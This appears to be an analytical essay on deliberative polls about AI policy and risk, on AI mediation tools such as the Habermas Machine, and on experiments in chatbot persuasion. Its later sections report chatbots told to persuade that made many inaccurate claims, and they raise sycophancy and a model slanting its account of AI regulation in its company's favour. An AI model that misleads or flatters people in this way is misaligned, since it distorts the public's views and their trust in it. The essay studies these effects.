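| Forum on AI agents, November 2025 | 503 in the US and India | None mentioned | Tasks and safeguards for agents | Final views only |

Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that 887 people took part in the 2024 forum, which was held in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Participants considered 19 proposals about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants in several countries came away much more convinced of AI's benefits. More of them agreed that agents make people more creative, and fewer thought that proactive agents are intrusive, but there was less agreement that AI will make people feel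 less lonely. The share of Turkish participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%, but technical ideas such as hallucination remained hard for many people.

A summary can omit the conditions participants attached to their support. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab lists support for human-like agents that respond to emotional cues among the forum's key findings. Stanford CDDRL reports that participants also wanted the agent to tell users when it was picking up on such cues.

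In the October 2025 deliberation, participants discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI Act, which covered algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical care (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). This was closer to AI risk than the Meta forums, since the harms include discrimination and the loss of a livelihood. Colorado's politicians were still arguing about the law at the time. Industry criticism had stalled several bills in a special legislative session that August (Arnold & Porter, *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough*, 2026), and the state later replaced the Act weeks before it would have taken effect (Davis Polk, *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules*). People in Colorado could therefore have changed their minds because of the news, which makes a separate Colorado control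 group valuable.

Both Colorado groups were small, however. If individual changes on a 0–10 scale have a standard deviation of s, the margin of error for a difference-in-differences is roughly

margin = 1.96 × s × √(1/participants + 1/controls)

If s is 3 points, the margin is 0.5 points for the national sample and 1.1 for Colorado. For an average country in the 2024 Meta forum, with about 177 participants and 207 controls, it is 0.6. Most of the effects measured at the 2023 forum were too small to detect in a sample the size of Colorado's, so a finding of "no significant change" there would be very weak evidence that opinions had not changed.

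Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in the November 2025 forum on AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but were more open to those uses if, for example, the user had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that they consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. These are opinions after deliberation, and without participants' earlier answers we can't tell how much deliberation influenced them. Many people might have accepted these uses with user approval before hearing any arguments.

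Similar polls continue to appear. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables* describes forums in which 550 people in the United States and India discussed devices such as AI-powered glasses and the privacy of bystanders. *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments*, also from the lab, includes a Taiwanese poll about using AI to improve the integrity of information. Because AI was the proposed remedy in that poll, a rise in support for it would not mean that people had become less worried about AI as a danger.

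### An hour on extinction

The Harvard event is the closest thing to a deliberative poll on extinction. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes, the moderator questioned him for 35, and the audience had another 13. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of extinction risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

Respondents chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares treated each answer as the middle of its range. The rise in the median from 50% to 70% was therefore a move of only one range. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". Someone who answers 70% on that assumption, but thinks there is a 50% chance that governments will step in and reduce the risk to 10%, has an overall estimate of 40%.

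The newcomers' estimates rose by 12 points on average, compared with 10 among people with moderate exposure to the subject and 3 among those who had heard a great deal about it. The experts' average fell by 4 points, but only two of the ten changed their answers, too few to establish a trend. Familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates before the event, but afterwards less familiar people gave higher estimates. However, the survey asked about familiarity only at the end, when people shaken by the talk might have felt, looking back, that they had known very little.

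The audience was self-selected and far from typical. Its average estimate before the talk was three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave to almost the same question in 2023. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The comparison also leaves out about half of the roughly 180 people who attended. Forty answered the first survey but not the second, and they may have been less impressed than those who answered both.

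Soares took part as an advocate. He could answer each of the moderator's counterarguments, but no sceptic had equal time to make a case. As a co-author of the paper, he also later helped analyse whether he had persuaded people.

News is less of a concern, even without a control group, since little happens in an hour. Chance doesn't explain the result either, because people who answered carelessly would have moved down about as often as up, and almost five times as many moved up as down. The design cannot rule out social pressure to agree with the speaker, a problem that Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Organisers could learn much more by randomly assigning volunteers to hear Soares, a sceptic or both. If each speaker moved the audience towards their own view, the Harvard shift would mostly reflect persuasion.

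### Net change and individual movement

Here are four people rating a proposal from 0 to 10, with two possible sets of later answers:

| Person | Before | After, if all move towards the middle | After, if people reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| D | 9 | 7 | 4 |

The average is 5 throughout, and both sets of later answers contain the same four numbers. In the first case, everyone keeps their place in the order. In the second, A overtakes B and D, and D drops below C. *Beyond Polarization* measures how far people keep their order with Kendall's τ (tau), the share of pairs who keep their order minus the share who swap. It is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, because three of the six pairs have swapped.

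Opinions were reordered slightly more among participants than controls at the 2023 Meta forum, and the same was true at the much larger 2022 forum, which had 6,342 participants and 6,101 controls. The 2022 forum concerned harm in online virtual worlds rather than AI. Median τ was 0.25 for participants and 0.30 for controls, so a typical pair had a 62% chance of keeping its order after deliberation and a 65% chance without it. The gap is small, but τ was lower for participants on 69 of 71 questions.

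*Beyond Polarization* treats reordering as a possible sign that people reconsidered their views instead of drifting towards the middle. But reordering could equally come from noise, since people who answered at random after a tiring weekend would also lower τ. The evidence for reconsideration would be stronger if those who changed places could explain why, or if they kept their new answers a month later.

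The controls show how loosely people hold many of these opinions. When people answer twice, those with extreme first answers tend to move back towards the average, partly because some of them had ticked an extreme by accident or on a whim. The strength of this tendency, m, is the correlation between people's first answers and their later changes, with the sign reversed. If the spread of answers stays about the same, m is linked to the correlation r between the two sets of answers:

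m = √((1 − r)/2)

If answers were completely random (r = 0), m would be 0.71. Among controls at the 2023 forum, the median m was 0.53, which implies an r of about 0.45. A control's first answer therefore accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the second. Among participants, m was 0.56, so deliberation may have softened extreme views slightly, but most of the softening would have happened without it.

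Some people started without an opinion. At the 2023 forum, the share of "no opinion" answers fell from 9.2% to 5.9% among participants and stayed at about 8% among controls. The statistics on reordering exclude these people, although helping them form a view may be one of the more useful effects of deliberation.

### Which part does the work?

The briefing, the small groups, the experts and the repeated survey questions could each change people's answers. Control groups only answer the survey, so they show the effect of the questions alone. In Norway, the control group's three averages barely changed, each moving by no more than 0.07 points. At the 2022 Meta forum, the control group's answers became less spread out on 69 of 71 questions, with a median fall in variance of about 7%.

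Measuring the effects of the other parts of a deliberative poll separately requires more experimental groups. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), the fuller account by Fishkin and his colleagues of the 2021 climate deliberation, cites two experiments that do this, by Farrar and colleagues (2010) and Sandefur and colleagues (2022). The Harvard event had no small-group discussions, which suggests that a speaker and some questions can be enough to change people's opinions about AI.

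The 2021 deliberation at American colleges, which covered political reform, climate and the economy, provides some evidence that group discussion influences opinions. Everyone had the same briefing, so the briefing can't explain why opinions moved differently in different rooms. The researchers used language models to score 6,232 statements by 617 students as opposed (0), neutral (1) or supportive (2), then compared each room's average score with how its members' opinions had moved. A room whose statements averaged 1.5 on a proposal moved about 0.8 points further towards it, on a 0–10 scale, than a room that averaged 1.

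Students whom the briefing had already convinced may simply have spoken in favour, so the researchers also looked at students who had said nothing on the topic. Their opinions also followed the tone of the room, by about 0.6 points for the same difference. The software had assigned rooms at random, so a silent student's own reaction to the briefing should have had little to do with what the others said. This makes it more likely that the discussion influenced opinions, though *Beyond Polarization* does not call the effect causal, because nobody controlled what people said.

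Supportive statements were associated with larger shifts in opinion when speakers justified them, while introducing new ideas made no detectable difference. A statement counted as justified if it included examples or anecdotes, so a vivid but misleading story would have qualified. This limits how encouraging the finding is for those who think people should respond to reasons. In a discussion of AI risk, a participant's story about a chatbot that went wrong might count as good justification and change others' opinions, whether or not the case was typical.

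In the climate deliberation, participants whose agreement with four factual statements about climate change rose, or who became more worried about the environment, also moved further towards supporting climate action. This link was stronger than among controls, and agreement with the factual statements rose most among those who had initially been most opposed to action. These results are consistent with changes in factual beliefs causing changes in policy views, but they would look much the same if people came to support the policy first and then accepted the facts that supported it.

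A study of AI risk could settle more of this by randomly assigning people to four conditions: surveys only, surveys and briefing, surveys with briefing and experts, and the full event. If discussion added 0.3 points to a 0–10 rating, and individual changes again had a standard deviation of 3, the study would need about 1,600 people per condition, or some 6,300 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number required would be higher in practice because people in the same room influence one another. Few mini-publics come near that size, but the 2022 Meta forum surveyed more than 12,000 people twice.

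### The group polarisation objection

Critics of public deliberation often cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who found that when like-minded people deliberate, their opinions become more extreme, an effect called group polarisation. Each member hears mostly arguments for the side the group already favours, and may also want to be seen as a good member of the group. On this view, people who are mildly worried or mildly optimistic about AI would become more so after talking with others who feel the same way, and holding thousands of such discussions at once would drive the public's opinions further apart.

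The wider research doesn't settle whether deliberation increases or reduces polarisation. *Beyond Polarization* cites a review of 80 papers, which split about evenly between the two findings. The results differ partly because researchers measure different things and call them all polarisation.

The deliberative pollsters reply that Sunstein's result doesn't apply to their groups, which bring together people from across the population to hear arguments from both sides. Fishkin and his colleagues also draw on the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who argued that people try harder to be accurate when they think their views will matter and when they must explain their reasons to others. In the 2021 climate deliberation, opinions on 22 of the 27 most polarised questions changed significantly compared with the control group. On many issues, Republican support for climate action rose from around 35% to 55%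 or more, while Democrats became more supportive of a new generation of nuclear plants.

This answers one version of the objection better than another. Suppose a room has equal numbers of Democrats, who rate a climate policy 8 out of 10, and Republicans, who rate it 4. After deliberating, the Democrats rate it 8.5 and the Republicans 6.5. The gap has halved from 4 points to 2, so the room has depolarised by the pollsters' definition. But its average has risen from 6 to 7.5, moving further from the midpoint in the direction it already leaned, as Sunstein's critique predicts. Nearly all the changes in the climate deliberation were towards doing more, so a sceptic could accept every figure and still suspect that the format pushes people towards the position with the best arguments in the briefing.

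The Norwegian results allow a small test of group polarisation. Participants initially leaned slightly in favour of using AI for refugees and sick leave, and slightly against using it for parole. If polarisation had driven the change, average support should have risen for the first two uses and fallen for parole. It rose by similar amounts for all three, so something the groups shared, perhaps the briefing or the experts, is a more likely explanation than their own leanings. The test is rough, because overall averages can hide groups that moved in opposite directions.

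Opinions on AI have converged more often than they have diverged. At the 2023 Meta forum, disagreement among participants fell on 40 of the 44 questions. It fell by more than 10% on 20 questions, compared with six among controls. Chang and colleagues also found that gaps between users and non-users of AI generally narrowed. However, the format does not guarantee convergence. At the forum on virtual worlds, disagreement grew on 28 of 71 questions among participants and on only two among controls.

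None of this protects an event that recruits badly. An open call for a discussion of AI extinction would probably attract people like the Harvard audience. Groups of them would fit Sunstein's description fairly well, even if the software divided speaking time carefully.

### Messages that mobilise

Unlike deliberative pollsters, campaigners need to know which risks will make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind.

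The survey ranked messages on six themes, with jobs first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was last or second-last in most demographic groups, but fourth among those aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that it ranked low because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers they have never experienced. The survey did not test these explanations.

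The ranking is also only relative. Some message has to come last even if people find all 18 persuasive, and three messages are too few to judge a theme well. Without one message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, the mental health theme would have averaged zero rather than less, meaning that people chose its messages as best and worst about equally often. Even the winning theme may not lead people to act. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw a threat to their own job as a political matter, and tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

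People's willingness to act on a risk can differ from how likely they think it is. A person might put the chance of extinction at 10% but sign nothing because they can't see what a petition would achieve. Another might contact a representative about children and chatbots while believing that serious harm is rare. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. Their own respondents saw short, one-sided messages and had no time to question them, so the study measured first reactions. It can't show whether deliberation would strengthen the response to messages about extinction, by making the argument less abstract, or weaken it, by exposing people to sceptics.

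An event advertised as a discussion of jobs will probably draw a broader crowd than one about extinction, but its participants may spend the weekend talking about jobs and form views on little else. A neutral invitation to discuss "the future of AI", followed by a briefing with a section on each risk, would avoid selecting participants according to which risks worry them.

### How long changes last

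A change of opinion that fades within weeks would matter little for policy, but most studies take their last measurement as participants are leaving. The climate deliberation is an exception. Researchers surveyed its participants and controls again in October 2022, a year after the event and shortly before the congressional elections, though the published follow-up concerns voting more than policy opinions.

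Taking part did not by itself strongly affect which party people wanted to win. But among deliberators, those who considered climate more important were much more likely to want a Democratic Congress, while in the control group the importance of climate made hardly any difference. The pattern did not appear for crime or democracy, which the deliberators had not discussed. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* takes this as evidence that the event produced more "deliberative voters", who connect their votes to their policy views.

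That comparison is flawed because people rated the importance of climate a year after the event, so deliberation may have changed who gave it a high rating. Deliberators who still thought climate unimportant after a weekend of arguments were probably firmer sceptics than controls who gave the same rating. They were 23% less likely than those controls to support a Democratic Congress, but some or all of that gap could reflect who was left in the group rather than a change in how anyone voted.

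Nobody seems to have published a comparable follow-up on AI, though one would not be hard to arrange. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab planned calls with participants from every Meta forum since 2022 to tell them what the company had done with the results, and a short survey could go out at the same time. The controls should get the survey too, because forgetting the arguments is only one reason participants' opinions may have shifted. Someone who discussed chatbots in 2023 may since have used an AI agent to book travel. If participants and controls now held similar opinions, the effect of deliberation would have worn off, even if both groups had changed their minds in the meantime. If the groups still differed, that would be the first good evidence that the effects of a weekend's discussion of AI can last.

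## AI as moderator, mediator and conversation partner

Using AI in a deliberation adds another influence on participants' opinions, and the strength of that influence depends on the AI's role. An AI that moderates the discussion mostly affects who speaks and when. One that drafts a statement for the group to endorse chooses the words and the emphasis. One that discusses the issue with each participant alone may supply most of the facts and arguments that person hears.

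### Managing the discussion

Stanford's platform, which queues speakers and prompts quiet ones, is the main example of AI managing a discussion. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes its use in six middle-income countries, although a human still moderated the sessions with experts.

Software in this role adds no arguments of its own, but it could still bias a discussion, for example if its prompts drew attention to one side's arguments more often than the other's.

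### Drafting a common statement

The Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind, has more influence because it writes the text that a group votes on. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on groups of about five people, who answered questions such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" Each question took about 15 minutes:

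1. Each person spends five minutes privately writing an opinion, usually with reasons. The average length is 65 words.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements that try to express the group's common ground.
3. A second, smaller model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. The software treats the predicted rankings as ballots and picks a winner. It uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that stops near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.
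5. The software repeats this process to produce several statements. Participants rank them, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite.
6. Each person privately writes a critique of that statement.
7. The machine uses the critiques to produce revised statements. Participants vote again, then choose between the best original and the best revision.

Participants preferred the revision about two-thirds of the time. They never spoke to one another and exchanged reasons only through the AI.

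The predicted vote in step 4 matters because participants see only the statements that win it. Suppose three of five people would prefer statement A to statement B, but the model wrongly predicts that one of the three prefers B. B then wins by three predicted votes to two, and the group may never see A. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that such errors could be systematic. The model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or who differ from the people whose rankings trained it, and the same kinds of people would then lose out across many groups.

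### How it compared with human mediators

In all, 5,734 UK adults took part in the research. The questions covered British public policy in general, so the results are only indirect evidence about deliberation on AI risk.

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's statements were longer (an average of 126 words, against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

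A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative than the human mediators', but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional. The machine's clearest advantage is speed, since it drafts a statement in seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

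### What happened to agreement

The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the minority's share of a group from the majority's. A 3–2 split scores 20 points and a 4–1 split scores 60. After people used the Habermas Machine, the average score rose by about 8 points. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average effect is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 23% to 39%.

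Agreement did not change in another 75 groups, where participants read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, so reading other people's opinions was not enough to produce this effect. The AI may not have been essential either, because in an exploratory analysis, groups converged by a similar amount when they had preferred the human mediator's statement. Having everyone write privately and then consider a common draft may matter more than who or what writes the draft.

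The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29% of each group on average, and a text analysis found that their opinions received 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revisions. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%.

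None of this makes a group's conclusion more accurate. The Habermas Machine does no fact-checking, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. Suppose all five members of a group wrongly believe that engineers can read an AI system's goals directly from its code. A faithful statement of their common ground would include the mistake, and everyone could endorse it. The machine would have worked as intended without reducing the group's shared bias.

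The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a group of 200 people that resembled the UK population. Its members discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions, without experts or a fact-finding stage. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change.

Since many groups moved in the same direction, the researchers checked whether the machine had caused the shift. Groups whose statements leaned further towards "agree" did not move significantly further that way. This is some evidence against a slant, but because the test relies on differences between groups, it would be poor at detecting a slant that affected every group equally. It also measured which side a statement favoured rather than whether its facts were right.

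### Reflection before the group meets

A chatbot can also talk to people one at a time before they meet. In October 2026, Li, Qian and colleagues reported an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three, in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. Each group discussed one of three policies by text: work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), an end to federal funding for public broadcasting, or police use of live facial recognition. The last policy involves AI risk, though a milder risk than catastrophe.

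All participants read a neutral summary of the policy, then spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they knew versus assumed, and how an opponent might reason. The chatbot was instructed to stay neutral and not supply facts. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and the control group watched an unrelated video.

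| Preparation | Changed their rating while preparing | Fall in the gap between a group's most extreme members during discussion | Average individual movement over the whole experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated video | 17.4% | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Written questions | 23.0% | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Chatbot | 30.1% | 0.56 | 0.73 |

The last two columns are in points on a seven-point scale. Opinions converged under all three conditions, and they converged most after the chatbot. Each fall is statistically significant by itself, but the difference between 0.37 and 0.56 could still be due to chance, so these results don't establish that the chatbot groups converged more than the others.

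The direction of opinion change did not differ between conditions. On average, people moved against facial recognition and Medicaid work requirements by about a third of a point each, and their views on public broadcasting barely changed. The chatbot seems to have affected when people changed their views, but not the views they ended up with. People who had talked to it moved more before the discussion, and those who had watched the video moved more during it. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer anyone.

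The chatbot groups had better discussions. About 62% of them scored above the median control group on an index of justification, respect and efforts to find agreement. The written questions produced no detectable improvement. The benefit appeared only in groups with both supporters and opponents of the policy, which suggests that organisers would gain little from preparing people who already agree.

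One reason for caution about these scores is that the same language model, Google's Gemma 4, ran the reflective conversations and graded the discussions. People may have picked up a style from the chatbot that the model grades more highly. The researchers compared its grades with those of another Google model and with human ratings of 108 messages, and found them consistent, which reduces this concern. The index also did not measure accuracy, and a well-justified, respectful argument can still rest on a false claim.

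### Discussing policy with a chatbot

Organisers could go further and let a chatbot discuss the policy itself with participants. In the experiment behind *DeliberationBench*, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six widely used models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of them discussed one of 12 policy topics, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest, the control group, talked about travel. The researchers wanted to observe the models' normal influence, so they gave them almost no instructions.

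The topics covered 65 proposals that participants in four deliberative polls had already considered between 2019 and 2023. Half of the topics came from the American part of the 2023 Meta forum, and the others concerned taxes and benefits, climate and energy, and voting. For each proposal, the researchers calculated how much average support changed after the chatbot conversations and compared this with the change in the original poll. For example, if support for nuclear power had risen in the poll, they checked whether it also rose among chatbot users.

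The two sets of shifts tended to go in the same direction. The association was statistically significant for both the Meta questions (p = 0.01) and the others (p = 0.02), and there was no sign of it among people who had talked about travel. These p-values don't measure how closely the shifts matched, and the chatbots and the polls could still have moved people in opposite directions on many proposals.

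On a scale from 0 to 10, the spread of opinion (standard deviation) fell by 0.13 points in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the chatbot conversations. The rise was not significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the conversations. One possible explanation is that chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy), which a stranger with opposing views is less likely to do.

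### Is a deliberative poll a fair standard?

*DeliberationBench* treats similarity to a deliberative poll as a sign of good influence. The practical advantage is that nobody has to decide in advance which opinion is correct. People who disagree about nuclear power, for example, can still agree that a balanced briefing and a discussion with opponents are a fair way to form a view.

But a fair process can produce a wrong answer. Somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing, and a chatbot may have learned from the same sources as the people who wrote it. If so, the two moving people in the same direction would be weak evidence that either is right. A chatbot might also have better information than an old briefing, in which case it should move people differently. The researchers accept this possibility, and recommend investigating large differences one by one instead of training models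 to copy the polls. They would be especially concerned about differences that benefit the company behind the model, an obvious risk when a chatbot discusses AI regulation.

The polls are also a noisy standard, since few of the American shifts at the Meta forum differed significantly from the control group's. This noise probably makes the association look weaker than it is, and it makes any single mismatch hard to interpret. The standard isn't available for catastrophic AI risk, because it requires a recent deliberative poll on the same questions.

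A similar direction of change is therefore modest evidence that these models did not manipulate people, but not that they made anyone's beliefs more accurate.

### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

The same kind of conversation can have a much larger effect when the AI is instructed to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. They instructed 19 models to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of one model's effect remained.

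Tailoring the arguments to the individual increased their effect by less than half a percentage point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the model was simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

More factual claims also meant more errors. The researchers used AI to check 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The AI rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation and only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A participant would have been given nine or ten inaccurate claims in a few minutes, with little chance to check them.

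The pattern held for other ways of making a model more persuasive. Under the most persuasive combination of methods, conversations averaged 22.1 claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, or about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation. Across all conditions, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%, or about 0.9 inaccurate claims.

The errors seem to be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims had no detectable link with persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. People apparently respond to the amount of evidence and can't easily tell how much of it is true. One training method made models more accurate without significantly changing how persuasive they were, so the trade-off between accuracy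 and persuasion isn't inevitable.

These experiments used models available up to May 2025, and current ones may make fewer mistakes. The results still show that a chatbot's influence depends heavily on instructions that participants never see. *DeliberationBench*, in which nobody told the models to persuade, found much smaller effects from conversations of similar length. An organiser who used AI in a consultation would therefore need to publish its instructions, so that outsiders could check whether it had been told to argue for one side.

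Fact-checking would address only part of the problem on AI risk. A checker can establish whether a company published a safety test, but people can still disagree about whether the test is useful evidence about the chance of losing control of a future system. A selection of accurate facts could push them towards either answer.

### One model in every room

If 1,000 people talk to the same chatbot, its mistakes may reach all of them and add to their shared bias (b in the error formula for large crowds). Averaging their judgements can't remove this bias.

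Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest that 1,000 people could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The Habermas Machine would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten results into a final statement. People could inspect the text at every level, which would make omissions easier to find. But because one model would do all the drafting, adding levels would not correct its biases. A tendency to soften warnings, for instance, could affect the text at all three stages. Nobody has yet shown that the method works with this many people.

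Using several models helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose organisers divide a very large crowd equally among k models. Each model shifts its users' average estimate away from the truth by a typical amount s, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The typical error that remains in the crowd's average is

remaining error = s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If s is 10 percentage points, the error with one model is 10 points. Using six models with uncorrelated errors reduces it to 4.1 points, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 9.1.

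There is some reason to fear that different models' errors are highly correlated. The six models in *DeliberationBench* came from six companies, and participants rated them quite differently for accuracy and enjoyment, yet their effects on opinions did not differ significantly overall. This doesn't prove that the models share errors, because they may all have moved people in a sensible direction. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could also have missed moderate differences. Still, the result gives organisers no reason to assume that six models would provide six independent views.

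Human checkers can catch mistakes that a second model would repeat. They could not practically read everything, since 1,000 conversations with 22 claims each would produce 22,000 claims. But the errors that matter most in a large crowd are the ones that recur, and these are the easiest to find in a sample. If a false claim appears in one conversation in five, a random sample of 20 transcripts has a 99% chance of containing it. The checkers still have to recognise the claim as false, so they should include people who disagree with each other about AI risk.

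Participants can do some of the checking themselves. In the Habermas Machine's procedure, they can object to a draft before it becomes final. Tessler and colleagues also propose showing people how the model predicts they will vote, so that they can correct the prediction. These checks protect people from being misrepresented, but they can't remove a factual error that participants and the model share.

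A more direct test would randomly assign some groups to each model and others to no AI. Comparing groups that used different models would reveal differences in the models' slants. Comparing them with the groups without AI would reveal whether all the models shifted people's views in the same direction, but not whether that direction was towards the truth.

### Who stays away

AI can also affect the result of a deliberation by changing who agrees to take part. In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 people in Germany, matched to the population on age, gender, region and education (*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, 2025). Each person read about six tasks in a deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The researchers described three of the tasks, chosen at random, as done by AI and the other three as done by humans, then asked people how interested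 they would be in taking part.

Interest was 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) lower when AI did the task, and people expected the deliberation to be of lower quality. They were especially wary of AI that summarised or organised arguments, which many researchers hope to use it for. For fact-checking, they rated AI about the same as humans.

The average effect is small, but it was larger among people who saw greater risks in AI, including risks to the economy and to human existence. The penalty grew by 0.13 points for each additional point on the researchers' index of perceived risk, so it would be about 0.56 points for someone two points above the average and 0.04 for someone two points below.

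Losing some people who distrust AI might not change the result of a consultation on pensions much, but in a consultation about AI, theirs are the views the organisers most need to hear. Suppose half the population is worried about AI, and 80% of them favour a pause in its development, compared with 40% of everyone else, so that overall support is 60%. If 10% of each group would join a human-run event, but an AI-run event would attract only 7% of the worried and still 10% of everyone else, support among the AI-run event's participants would be about 56% before any discussion.

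The survey measured stated interest rather than attendance, so the actual loss of participants could be smaller or larger. Many people said they liked the process after using the Habermas Machine, and experience may reduce distrust, but people decide whether to accept an invitation before they have that experience.

Organisers could measure how much AI moderation deters people who are worried about AI by asking everyone they invite about AI risk before describing the event, then randomly offering some an AI-run discussion and others a human-run one. If worried people declined the AI version more often, organisers could give more weight to the answers of the worried people who attended. That would restore the balance of opinion in the final survey, but other participants would still hear fewer of their arguments during the discussions. Offering human-run groups to anyone who prefers them would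 bring some of those arguments back, but would require more human moderators.

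## Turning thousands of views into one judgement

Organisers who have collected thousands of views need a rule for combining them into one result. A deliberative poll can report an average for each question because everyone answers the same list. On a statement-voting platform, participants add statements during the voting, and many people vote on only a fraction of them. The rule therefore has to handle many missing votes, and the choice of rule can determine which statement ranks first.

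### How Polis finds opinion groups

Polis, the best-known of these platforms, is open-source software that Taiwan used when deciding how to regulate Uber. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can also add statements of up to 140 characters, but they can't reply to anyone else's. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed the records of 119 Polis conversations. The typical organiser wrote 23 statements before voting began. A typical first visit lasted about four minutes, and fewer than one in ten participants are known to have returned.

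The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. In this small example, 1 means agree, −1 means disagree and a dash means the person has not voted:

| Person | Pause the largest AI models | Ban AI from hiring decisions | Leave AI companies alone | Label AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | – | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | – |
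| 4 | −1 | −1 | – | 1 |

The software fills each gap with the average of the other votes in its column. Person 2 has voted exactly like person 1, so they would probably support the hiring ban too, but the software enters −0.33, the average of 1, −1 and −1. This tends to pull people who have cast few votes towards the middle.

The next step, principal component analysis, reduces the table to two dimensions by finding the combinations of statements on which people differ most. Each person becomes a point on a map, close to people who vote alike. Here nearly all the differences lie along one line, with support for a pause and a hiring ban at one end and support for leaving companies alone at the other. The statement about labels does not separate people, because everyone who voted on it agreed.

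Polis then sorts the people on the map into opinion groups using a method called k-means. This method places several centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Polis tries between two and five groups and favours the number that separates people most clearly. It leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes, unless they have voted on every statement available to them.

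### Scoring agreement across groups

A simple count of votes would let the largest group win every time. Polis therefore also ranks statements by how well they do in every group:

cross-group score = product over all groups of (agree + 1)/(votes + 2)

Each fraction estimates the chance that a random member of that group agrees. Passes count as votes, so they lower the score. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted, and stop a few votes from producing an estimate of 0% or 100%.

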